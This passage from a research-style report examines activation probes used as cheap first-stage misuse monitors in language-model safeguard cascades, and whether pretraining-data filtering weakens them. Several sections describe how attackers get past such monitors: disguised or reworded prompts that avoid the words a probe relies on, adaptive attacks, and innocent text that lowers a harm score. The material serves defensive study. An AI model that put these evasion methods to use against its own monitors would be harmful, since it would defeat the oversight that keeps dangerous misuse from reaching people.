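| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two language models | 27.8 | 360 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 | 198,000 |

The system with the probe needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the two-model cascade. It refuses slightly more exchanges than either of them, by 120 to 140 per million. The paper's introduction compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% (3,800 per million) that an earlier Anthropic study reported, but the probe can't account for that improvement because both intermediate systems had already achieved it without one.

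### How well do these systems resist attackers?

The last two columns of the table show results from tests in which Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. Each attacker had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

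That is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. At the previous generation's rate, they would produce 3.7 on average, and if the attempts were independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. The results support the claim that a probe can replace most of the compute-heavy monitoring without an obvious loss of robustness, but they don't show that it makes the system harder to break.

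Stronger attackers can also find jailbreaks that a bounty program misses. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-model cascade either, but experts outside the program later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The 2025 study did not test the probes against people who were deliberately targeting them. Its attack prompts came from people who were trying to break Claude 3.5 models and did not know about the probes, which read the activations of a Claude 3 model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might do relatively worse against people who target them directly, partly because the probe is built into the model under attack. A cascade also makes the attacker's task simpler, because a prompt that the first stage scores as clearly harmless never reaches the stronger classifier.

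Google's results are less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce disguised versions of attack prompts, then checked that the answers were harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, Flash missed 20.7% and Pro missed 33.9%. A linear probe with a moving average missed 14.2%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence.

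These failure rates are not comparable with Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Google counted every disguised prompt that got past the monitor, while Anthropic counted only strategies that worked on at least six of eight questions. Anthropic's system also checked the model's answers, so it could still detect an attack after the prompt had passed, whereas Google's monitors checked only inputs. Requests for help with cyber-attacks are also hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming.

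### Which deployed systems use probes?

Google has put probes against cyber-attacks into public versions of Gemini, but the error rates above come from experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from the deployed probes. Anthropic has described its own use of probes in several documents about new models.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for cyber misuse that measure activations while the model generates a response. The company's safeguards team would use them to detect and respond to misuse. They said the company might also block traffic in real time, which they acknowledged would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model refers more generally to "enhanced monitoring for cyber misuse".

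Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, with access limited to selected partners. In its system card, Anthropic describes "probe classifiers" that monitor three categories of use. Prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, almost never has a harmless purpose. High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, sometimes does, and ordinary dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities, often does. The probes did not block anything in this release, because the partners needed the model for security work. For general releases of models with strong cyber abilities, Anthropic planned to block prohibited use and much of the high-risk dual use.

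In June, Anthropic deployed a probe as the first filter for Claude Fable 5, the public configuration of a model that trusted partners could use with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two configurations describes the same kind of cascade as *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic by reading internal activations and escalates suspicious conversations to a language model classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block a request. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. The training data gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since Anthropic considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

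The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test in which the model has to build working exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The whole cascade therefore had a recall of 99.3% on tasks whose purpose was not hidden. The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300, so the model could do some work on the exploit first. Based on its wider testing, Anthropic concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

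Filters with high recall also catch legitimate requests. In a later post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it deliberately set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models. As a result, the safeguards block many requests the company would prefer to allow, including a large fraction of low-risk work such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions also sends users to the older model.

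The evidence on the monitoring system for Claude Opus 5, released in July, is second-hand. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that the system uses the same combination of an activation probe and a language model classifier. It also reports that the safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is also weaker at cyber offence, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

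These documents do not always specify whether a "classifier" reads activations. The post about the safety margin refers throughout to "classifiers", and only the system card states that the cyber safeguards start with a probe. The introduction to the Fable 5 card also lists classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities and for work on frontier AI development, without specifying their inputs. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces "additional safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, a phrase that could cover either kind of monitor. The difference matters when a model's pretraining data has been filtered, because filtering could weaken a probe on the model's activations but not a separate classifier.

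## Does a harm probe detect harm, or only topic and wording?

Fitting a probe finds whatever direction in the activations best separates the examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. If the two groups also differ in vocabulary or subject, the probe may pick up that difference instead of harm. A prompt could score high because it contains alarming words, because it is about a sensitive subject such as virology, because it asks for something harmful, or because the model is about to refuse it. These properties usually occur together. Each prompt in the table below differs from the next in only one of them.

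| Prompt | Alarming word | Virology | Harmful | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which computer virus did the most damage?" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Which respiratory virus did the most damage?" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "How could I make a respiratory virus do more damage?", inside a jailbreak that works | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same question without the jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

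A probe that detects the word "virus" flags all four prompts, and one that detects virology flags all but the computer question. A probe that detects harm flags the request for a more damaging virus with or without the jailbreak, while one that detects refusal flags that request only without the jailbreak.

How much pretraining filtering could weaken a probe also depends on what the probe detects. The word "virus" and the subject of virology appear in news reports, school textbooks and medical advice, most of which a filter aimed at weapons would keep. Rathi and Radford's probes could still recognise medical text in models that had never trained on it. Probably far fewer documents show the difference between a routine laboratory method and one that makes a pathogen more dangerous, and the filter is meant to remove those documents. A model's tendency to refuse comes largely from later safety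 training, so filtering would affect it only indirectly. Filtering would therefore do little to weaken a probe that detects words and topics, but such a probe is poor at distinguishing a virologist from an attacker even without filtering.

### Alarming words and stock phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate lists of malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but recognised only between 0.4% and 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a different list. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original sources, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough for that task. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in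 different ways.

In a more direct test, the language model GPT-4o rewrote the malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their phrasing. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, because they flagged most of the harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the harmless versions, accuracy on those rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the style in which people write lists of malicious prompts.

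The failure is largely due to the training data. The harmless examples were general instructions, so training did not penalise a probe for relying on style. Anthropic's and Google's training sets, by contrast, include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. The collapse on AdvBench may also be partly due to the choice of threshold. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a single threshold, and a probe's scores can shift between datasets while still ranking most harmful prompts above harmless ones.

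When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models may therefore hold information about harm that a probe on the bare prompt misses. That would favour suffix probes, which append such a question before reading the activations. But they report this test only for ordinary instructions and openly malicious prompts, which are easy to tell apart by their words, and not for the "make a bread" prompts.

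Removing obvious words from the training data helps only to a limited extent. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for examples of high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice, it relied too much on certain words. They therefore had it invent varied situations first, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. In a shorter account of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say they also fitted a word-count classifier to the roughly 8,000 examples and removed those it classified most confidently.

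Their probe still made mistakes over single words. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency". Reassuring words could cause the opposite error. The probe failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". In a request about a signal jammer, it treated "jammer" as a sign of high stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it rated the request low-stakes. These examples come from about 100 prompts that the researchers wrote to find weaknesses, so they don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

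He and colleagues tested the same weakness more systematically in biology. They took 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model place each one in 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. They kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this test than on the usual biology data. So did a classifier fine-tuned from a whole language model, which shows that reliance on keywords is not limited to small probes.

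The paper's training method achieved a higher AUROC on the keyword test than Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss, by 1.5 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 points on Qwen3. A probe trained this way correctly did not flag a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a fictional disease. But most probes still flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

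### When harmless and harmful prompts share their words

A probe can learn not to rely on alarming words if they appear in both the safe and the unsafe prompts it is trained on, as they do in XSTest. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and always tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its training data. For comparison, he fitted several classifiers that used only the text. The best of these, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931.

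XSTest rules out a simple keyword detector, since the probes clearly used more than spelling, but it doesn't show that they detect harm. "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" also differ in subject, and a probe could separate them by detecting that one is about software.

The probes' advantage was smaller on prompts from other sources. Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. The advantage ranged from 0.20 on the largest model to 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference was too small to be sure of.

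At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of a sample of ordinary instructions. These results fall between those expected from a probe that responded only to how alarming a prompt sounds, which would flag the first two groups about equally often, and a perfect harm detector, which would flag none of the harmless prompts. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so people might disagree about whether some of the apparent false positives are harmless.

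### How much of the score comes from the subject?

A probe's results depend heavily on which harmless examples the test includes. In one test by He and colleagues, the harmful examples were attackers' attempts to get information about weapons. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.6% on the version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates when the harmless examples were random harmless conversations from WildChat. The same probe, tested with the same harmful examples, scored 68.0% when the harmless examples were WildChat conversations about chemistry.

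The probe must also detect something besides the subject, because random scoring would get only about 2% on this measure. Part of what it detects may be style. The same probe scored 99.9% when the harmless examples were science exam questions, possibly because those questions look unlike requests to a chatbot.

The gaps are even larger in biology. A probe using attention in rolling windows, a design from Google's Gemini work, scored 93.4% when the harmless examples were random chats, but 19.6% on a set of biology conversations, only some of which broke Anthropic's rules. The probe that He and colleagues developed fell from 96.0% to 68.3%. The harmful examples also changed between the two test sets, so the subject may not explain the whole drop. Still, a probe that scores above 90% against ordinary chat can be poor at telling which biology conversations break the rules.

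To test whether probes respond to the literal characters of a prompt, He and colleagues disguised prompts with five ciphers, such as replacing each letter with a numeric code. Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the ciphers, and the probes' AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.67. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to read each cipher and applied the same probes without retraining them, and the AUROCs rose to at least 0.96. The disguised prompts contained no recognisable keywords, so the probes must have been responding to what the model had decoded. The experiment can't show whether they detected harm or just the subject. The results do show that a probe depends heavily on the model's ability to interpret a text, although a filtered model would normally still be able to read the words of a request about its missing subject.

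### Do the same signals survive further training?

When Tsatsos moved his probes from the four base models to the chat and reasoning models built from them, the probes' AUROC stayed almost the same on XSTest and changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. But the "safety direction", which is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones, had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors.

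To see how surprising this is, one can convert an AUROC into the distance between the average safe and unsafe scores, measured in standard deviations:

separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the formula assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If rotation by an angle θ were the only reason for a loss, the old probe would keep a share cos θ of a refitted probe's separation. In the reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rotation was 34.9 degrees, so the expected share is 82%. On that model, the old probe had an AUROC of 0.875, which gives a separation of 1.63, and a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.881, which gives 1.67. The old probe therefore kept about 98% of the separation.

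In all four reasoning models, the share was between 88% and 98%, higher than expected from the angle. Part of the rotation is probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How". These generally rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

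The old probes also still flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged 38% to 68% of such prompts from OR-Bench on the reasoning models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. Further training preserved the probes' ranking of prompts much better than it preserved the accuracy of their flagging threshold.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Probes work on base models, which is evidence that they don't need the refusal behaviour that developers add later. Wang and colleagues also found little difference between base models and chat models. But chat models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a probe trained on a chat model could learn to predict refusal rather than harm. Such a probe would do little to prevent misuse, because it would give low scores to the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

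Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the activations of three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that the chat format adds after it. At the end of the request, the activations grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful prompt or wrongly refuse a harmless one. At the end of the markers, they grouped prompts by whether the model would refuse. A developer can therefore reduce the influence of refusal on a harm probe by reading the activations at the end of the request, before the markers.

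Zhao and colleagues built a monitor from activations at the earlier position, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The monitor compares a prompt's activations with the average of each group, so it needs no fitted weights. They tested it on harmless prompts that sound alarming and that the model had wrongly refused. It classified 79% to 100% of these correctly, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 84% for Meta's external classifier, Llama Guard 3. Alarming words and refusal can't explain this result, because both would have pushed the scores towards harmful.

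The monitor did less well on harmful requests that the models had answered. It caught 94% of them on Llama 2, but only 59% on Llama 3 and 55% on Qwen2. It also missed 25% to 58% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 missed at least 82% of them. In some of these jailbreaks, the rewording lowered the harmfulness score as well as the tendency to refuse.

The harmfulness direction also varied between risk categories, whereas the refusal direction stayed much the same. If that holds more generally, filtering out text about one hazard could weaken a probe for that hazard without weakening probes for other hazards.

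A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by asking models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations on harmless prompts, the models began to switch from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is causal evidence that the models use the harmfulness direction when judging prompts. Tsatsos ran no such test on his probes, but a probe used for monitoring doesn't need one.

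### Can a first-stage filter rely on correlates of harm?

A first-stage filter doesn't have to recognise harm precisely, as long as it escalates most harmful exchanges without using too much compute. Suppose that 2% of a service's traffic is about biology and that a probe flags all of it, harmful or not. Based on the compute estimate for Anthropic's second-stage classifier, the cascade would use 0.02 × 64 = 1.3, compared with 3.5 for the production system. Such a probe could be an excellent first filter for biological weapons, even though it would block far too many harmless exchanges if used alone.

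McKenzie and colleagues defend their probes on similar grounds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best language model monitor caught only 55% of high-stakes cases, and their best probe caught 43%. At false positive rates of 20% to 40%, the probe's recall was much better. Its average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of monitors built on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and it used roughly a millionth of the computation. Adding 256 labelled examples from the deployment data to the probe's training raised its AUROC above 0.97, higher than any language model monitor's. The monitors had no such extra training, so this comparison favours the probe.

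This defence handles false alarms better than missed attacks. An attacker chooses the wording of a request and can leave out the words or phrasing that a probe relies on, so that the request never reaches the second stage. Wang and colleagues' probes missed more than half of the requests in AdvBench, although none of those requests were disguised. A lower threshold might have caught more of them, but the researchers did not report results at other thresholds.

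The second stage may not correct every false alarm either. Keywords also misled the fine-tuned classifier in He et al., so both stages could flag the same legitimate questions. In Anthropic's production system, the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so its bias towards certain words or subjects can affect which requests the system refuses.

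## Why might filtering the training data remove what a probe reads?

Filtering might harm probes because a model develops features that help it predict its training text. If filtering makes some kind of content rare, the feature for that content would become weak or share its direction with unrelated features. A linear probe would then separate harmful from harmless prompts less well, so the monitor would miss more attacks at a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable.

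During pretraining, the loss for each token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a feature for one class of dangerous laboratory methods lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in 100,000. It then lowers the average loss by 0.000005. If a filter removes 99% of those tokens, that reduction shrinks a hundredfold, and the few that remain have little influence on the model's weights.

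### More features than dimensions

A small benefit matters because an activation has limited room for features. An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and text has far more properties that would help with prediction. Networks can fit in more features through superposition, in which the features' directions are only roughly at right angles. This causes interference, where an active feature also changes the readings along overlapping directions.

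Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with small networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h, then try to recover the list:

h = Wx

recovered x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, and each feature has an importance I_i that determines how much errors in recovering it count. In a simpler version without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

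loss ≈ sum over i of I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j(W_i·W_j)²

Giving a feature a direction of full length removes its term from the first sum, while overlap between directions adds to the second.

With the ReLU, the result depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

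The small models switched abruptly between dropping a feature, letting it share space and giving it its own dimension. If large models do the same, filtering might barely affect a feature until its importance falls below some level, then remove it completely. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

These experiments also made all the features equally rare, whereas a filter makes one kind of content rarer and leaves the rest alone. Rarity lowers the benefit of representing a feature, but it also reduces interference, because a rare feature is seldom active at the same time as the features it overlaps with. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones add less to the model's loss when packed together.

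### Measuring how much a rare feature overlaps with others

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a case closer to filtering. They define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and the direction of any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i·v_j|

Each v is a direction scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In the pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The cosines of these angles are about 0.31 and −0.81, so the entanglement is 0.81.

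The absolute value matters for a monitor. If an innocent feature points in nearly the opposite direction to a harm feature, text that activates it lowers the harm score. An attacker could then hide a request by adding such text.

Li and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with only four numbers in each activation. Its training data came from three random processes that produced sequences of the same four symbols. Each process contributed four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated all 12 as features. They then varied how much data one process contributed, and trained the model ten times on each mixture from different random starting points.

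Twelve directions in four dimensions have to overlap. For N directions in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives

lower bound = √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

In the trained models, the features from the two common processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the bound. The features from the rare process were even more entangled when their data was scarcest, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the average of the others as their data increased.

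This result supports the second step of the argument in a setting where the researchers controlled everything except the random starting point. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model, which has thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of features. Li and colleagues also measured the angles between directions here rather than how many examples a probe would miss. They later trained Olmo-1B, a language model, with different amounts of toxic text to see whether the pattern held.

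### Frequency and linear structure in larger models

Other evidence comes from how language models store facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, to its activation for the answer, "trumpet". They used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model's answer changed to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar", a share they call the map's causality.

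Causality was strongly correlated (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the pretraining text. It was usually above 90% once a relation's subject-answer pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The pattern also held at intermediate stages of training in the OLMo models, so it isn't just a difference between finished models.

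With thresholds like these, it would matter how completely a filter removes examples. If a relation appeared 200,000 times in the original corpus, a filter that removed 99% of them would leave 2,000, still above the threshold for OLMo-7B. But Merullo and colleagues studied facts, and a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may need more or fewer examples.

In one of their exceptions, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. A single linear map captured this knowledge poorly, with a causality of only 44%. If the same happened with dangerous knowledge, a model could help an attacker while a linear probe missed the request. Rathi and Radford found the reverse in their filtered models, where probes recognised medical text although the models had lost the medical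 knowledge.

### How a small loss of separation becomes many missed attacks

A fitted probe can avoid interference, but it loses some of the harm signal by doing so. Suppose the harm direction has a cosine of c with the direction of one innocent feature. If the probe's weights are at right angles to the innocent direction, that feature no longer affects the score, but the probe picks up only √(1 − c²) of the harm signal. If the remaining noise is equally strong in every direction, the separation between harmful and harmless scores shrinks by the same factor. A cosine of 0.66 would reduce a separation of 4 standard deviations to 3.

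The following example, which is illustrative and not based on measurements, shows what that reduction would do to a monitor. Suppose again that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and

recall = Φ(d − t)

The threshold t is measured in standard deviations above the harmless mean. When d falls from 4 to 3, the AUROC falls only from about 0.998 to 0.983. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where t is about 3.09, the same drop in d reduces recall from 82% (Φ(0.91)) to 46% (Φ(−0.09)).

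| False positive rate | Recall when d = 4 | Recall when d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 46% |
| 1% | 95% | 75% |
| 5.5% | 99% | 92% |

The last row uses the escalation rate of the probe in Anthropic's production cascade. Recall falls much less at this threshold, but the share of attacks that the probe misses still rises from about 0.8% to 8%. To restore its original recall, the probe would have to escalate about 27.5% of harmless traffic, five times as much.

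Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, and the result at a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on the extreme tail, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable. Even so, a study that reports only AUROC or average accuracy could find almost no difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model when a monitor would perform very differently on the two.

### What the remaining text can still teach

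Filtering makes a feature rare only if the feature is useful mainly for predicting the removed text. News reports describe poisonings, medical advice explains which substances are dangerous, court judgments discuss intent, and thrillers often feature people who hide their plans. To predict this text, a model can use features that are also relevant to requests for help with weapons.

A linear probe can combine such features even if the model has no single feature for the combination. Suppose one feature is 1 when a text mentions a dangerous substance, another is 1 when someone in the text wants to hurt people, and each is 0 otherwise. With a weight of 2 on each and a constant of −3, the raw score is 1 if both are present and −1 if only one is. A probe that flags positive scores would flag a text about someone planning to poison people, but not a toxicology lecture or a description of a bar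 fight.

This works less well when an attacker hides the intent. The probe then has to detect danger from the technical steps alone, and the filter is meant to remove the text that would teach a model that those steps are dangerous.

Real filters also miss some documents. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, gives an example where 15% of medical documents would remain in the corpus at the threshold that best balances missed documents against wrongly removed ones. It also cites earlier work in which a model's loss on a filtered subject fell quickly when even a few documents got through. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A few leftover passages might therefore be enough for a model to form a useful feature, though they could also restore some of the ability that the developer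 wanted to remove.

Models can sometimes infer facts that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed city, "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food. But the researchers call this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models. GPT-3.5 also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect that knowledge to a new name, whereas a model that has never read about a hazard would have to build the concept itself.

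Models of DNA sequences provide some support for both sides. *ViroBench* (2026) compares how well such models classify viruses and finds that the range of viruses in the training data mattered more than model size, as the argument for feature loss would predict. Yet one model, AIDO.DNA-7B, was highly competitive even though its training data contained no viral sequences. The researchers suggest that it learned from remnants of viruses embedded in other organisms' genomes. Language models might learn about a removed subject from similar traces in related text, but an analogy with DNA is weak evidence that they do.

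### What the prompt itself supplies

A probe can use information in the prompt as well as what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a request to make a disease spread faster without the health authorities noticing consists of ordinary words. Those words all appear in the filtered training data, so the model can combine them through attention even if that data included nothing about biological weapons.

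A prompt that uses only technical terms is a less dependable source of information about harm. If an attacker names an obscure compound and asks for the next step in a procedure, the filtered model's activations would still encode the spelling of the name, but the spelling doesn't show that the compound is a precursor to a nerve agent. A probe could memorise the names in its training examples, but this wouldn't help with compounds missing from them. Tests on prompts that state their purpose may therefore overstate how well a probe would work against people who try to evade it.

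### Recognising unfamiliar text

A filtered model may also process text differently when its subject was removed from the training data, because the text is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford propose this to explain why their models could still tell medical text from other text. They suggest that learning to refuse medical questions may only require a model to separate tokens it was trained on from tokens it was not. A probe could use the same difference even if the model understood no medicine.

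They expect toxicity to be harder to detect. Even after filtering, a model will have seen most of the words in toxic text, because they also appear in harmless contexts. An insult may therefore look familiar to the model, and a probe has to detect how the words are used.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor sign of harm. A virologist's question about a safe procedure could be as unfamiliar to a filtered model as a request for help with a weapon, and so could a new product name or a message in a rare language. These false positives would be tolerable in a first-stage filter if such harmless text made up a small share of traffic, as with a probe that detects only the topic.

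### What complete filtering guarantees

Even perfect filtering would not prove that the harm feature was gone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that complete filtering can make a model's weights statistically independent of the removed documents without determining the model's internal geometry. By geometry they mean how the model's outputs would respond to changes in its weights. A probe reads feature directions instead, so the theorem doesn't show that a harm feature survives filtering.

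They explain that the independence result concerns a particular collection of harmful documents, not everything a model might know about the harmful task. Safe documents can also support that task, so a developer can't infer from the absence of harmful documents that the model has no features related to harm. The only way to find out is to fit a probe to the filtered model and test it.

### Where the two views predict different results

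If filtering removes the feature, a probe should do worse on the filtered model even after careful refitting. If related text and the prompt supply enough information, refitting should close most of the gap. The comparison has to use recall at a low false positive rate.

| Test | If filtering removes the feature | If other sources are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Return the removed text in stages | Recall rises, perhaps abruptly | Recall changes little |
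| Compare harmful requests with legitimate ones in the same field | Filtering causes a large loss | Filtering causes a small loss |
| Remove related news, fiction and medical text as well | Little further loss | A large further loss |

Comparing models of different sizes could help show why a feature was lost. If the cause is competition for space, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should narrow as the number of dimensions grows. Extra dimensions won't help if the remaining text doesn't contain the distinction at all.

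A probe that detects a filtered subject by its unfamiliarity should behave differently from one that relies on what the model learned from related text. The first should separate the missing subject from everyday conversation, but struggle to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones within that subject. It should also work better after a developer removes a whole technical field than after they remove toxic language, because toxic vocabulary remains in the rest of the corpus.

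## What happens to the representation of toxicity when toxic text is filtered out?

In two studies, researchers changed the amount of toxic text in a model's training data, then measured how well they could use the model to recognise toxicity. In the first, they removed toxic documents from ordinary corpora, and classifiers built on the resulting models got worse. In the second, they added posts from a very toxic forum to a clean corpus, and linear probes got slightly better. Both results fit the idea that filtering weakens the model's representation of toxicity, but the average changes were small and neither study measured recall at a low false positive rate.

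### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They used different versions of two public corpora: C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, web pages, scientific papers and code. They scored each document from 0 to 1 for toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that people had labelled for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They then removed every document above a chosen threshold, so "toxic" here means only a high score from this classifier.

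For each of three datasets, they then fine-tuned each model to tell toxic text from harmless text and measured its AUROC on held-out examples. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, and ToxiGen covers subtle attacks on minority groups. DynaHate contains hate speech collected in several adversarial rounds, and they used the third and fourth. The table gives the results for C4, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

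| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
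| Above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

On C4, the strictest filter lowered the AUROC by an average of 5.2% relative to the unfiltered model. The same threshold lowered it by 2.7% on the Pile. Removing the least toxic text from C4 instead raised it by 1.4%. Developers use toxicity filters to make models generate less toxic text, and the strictest filter roughly halved the toxicity of the C4 model's output.

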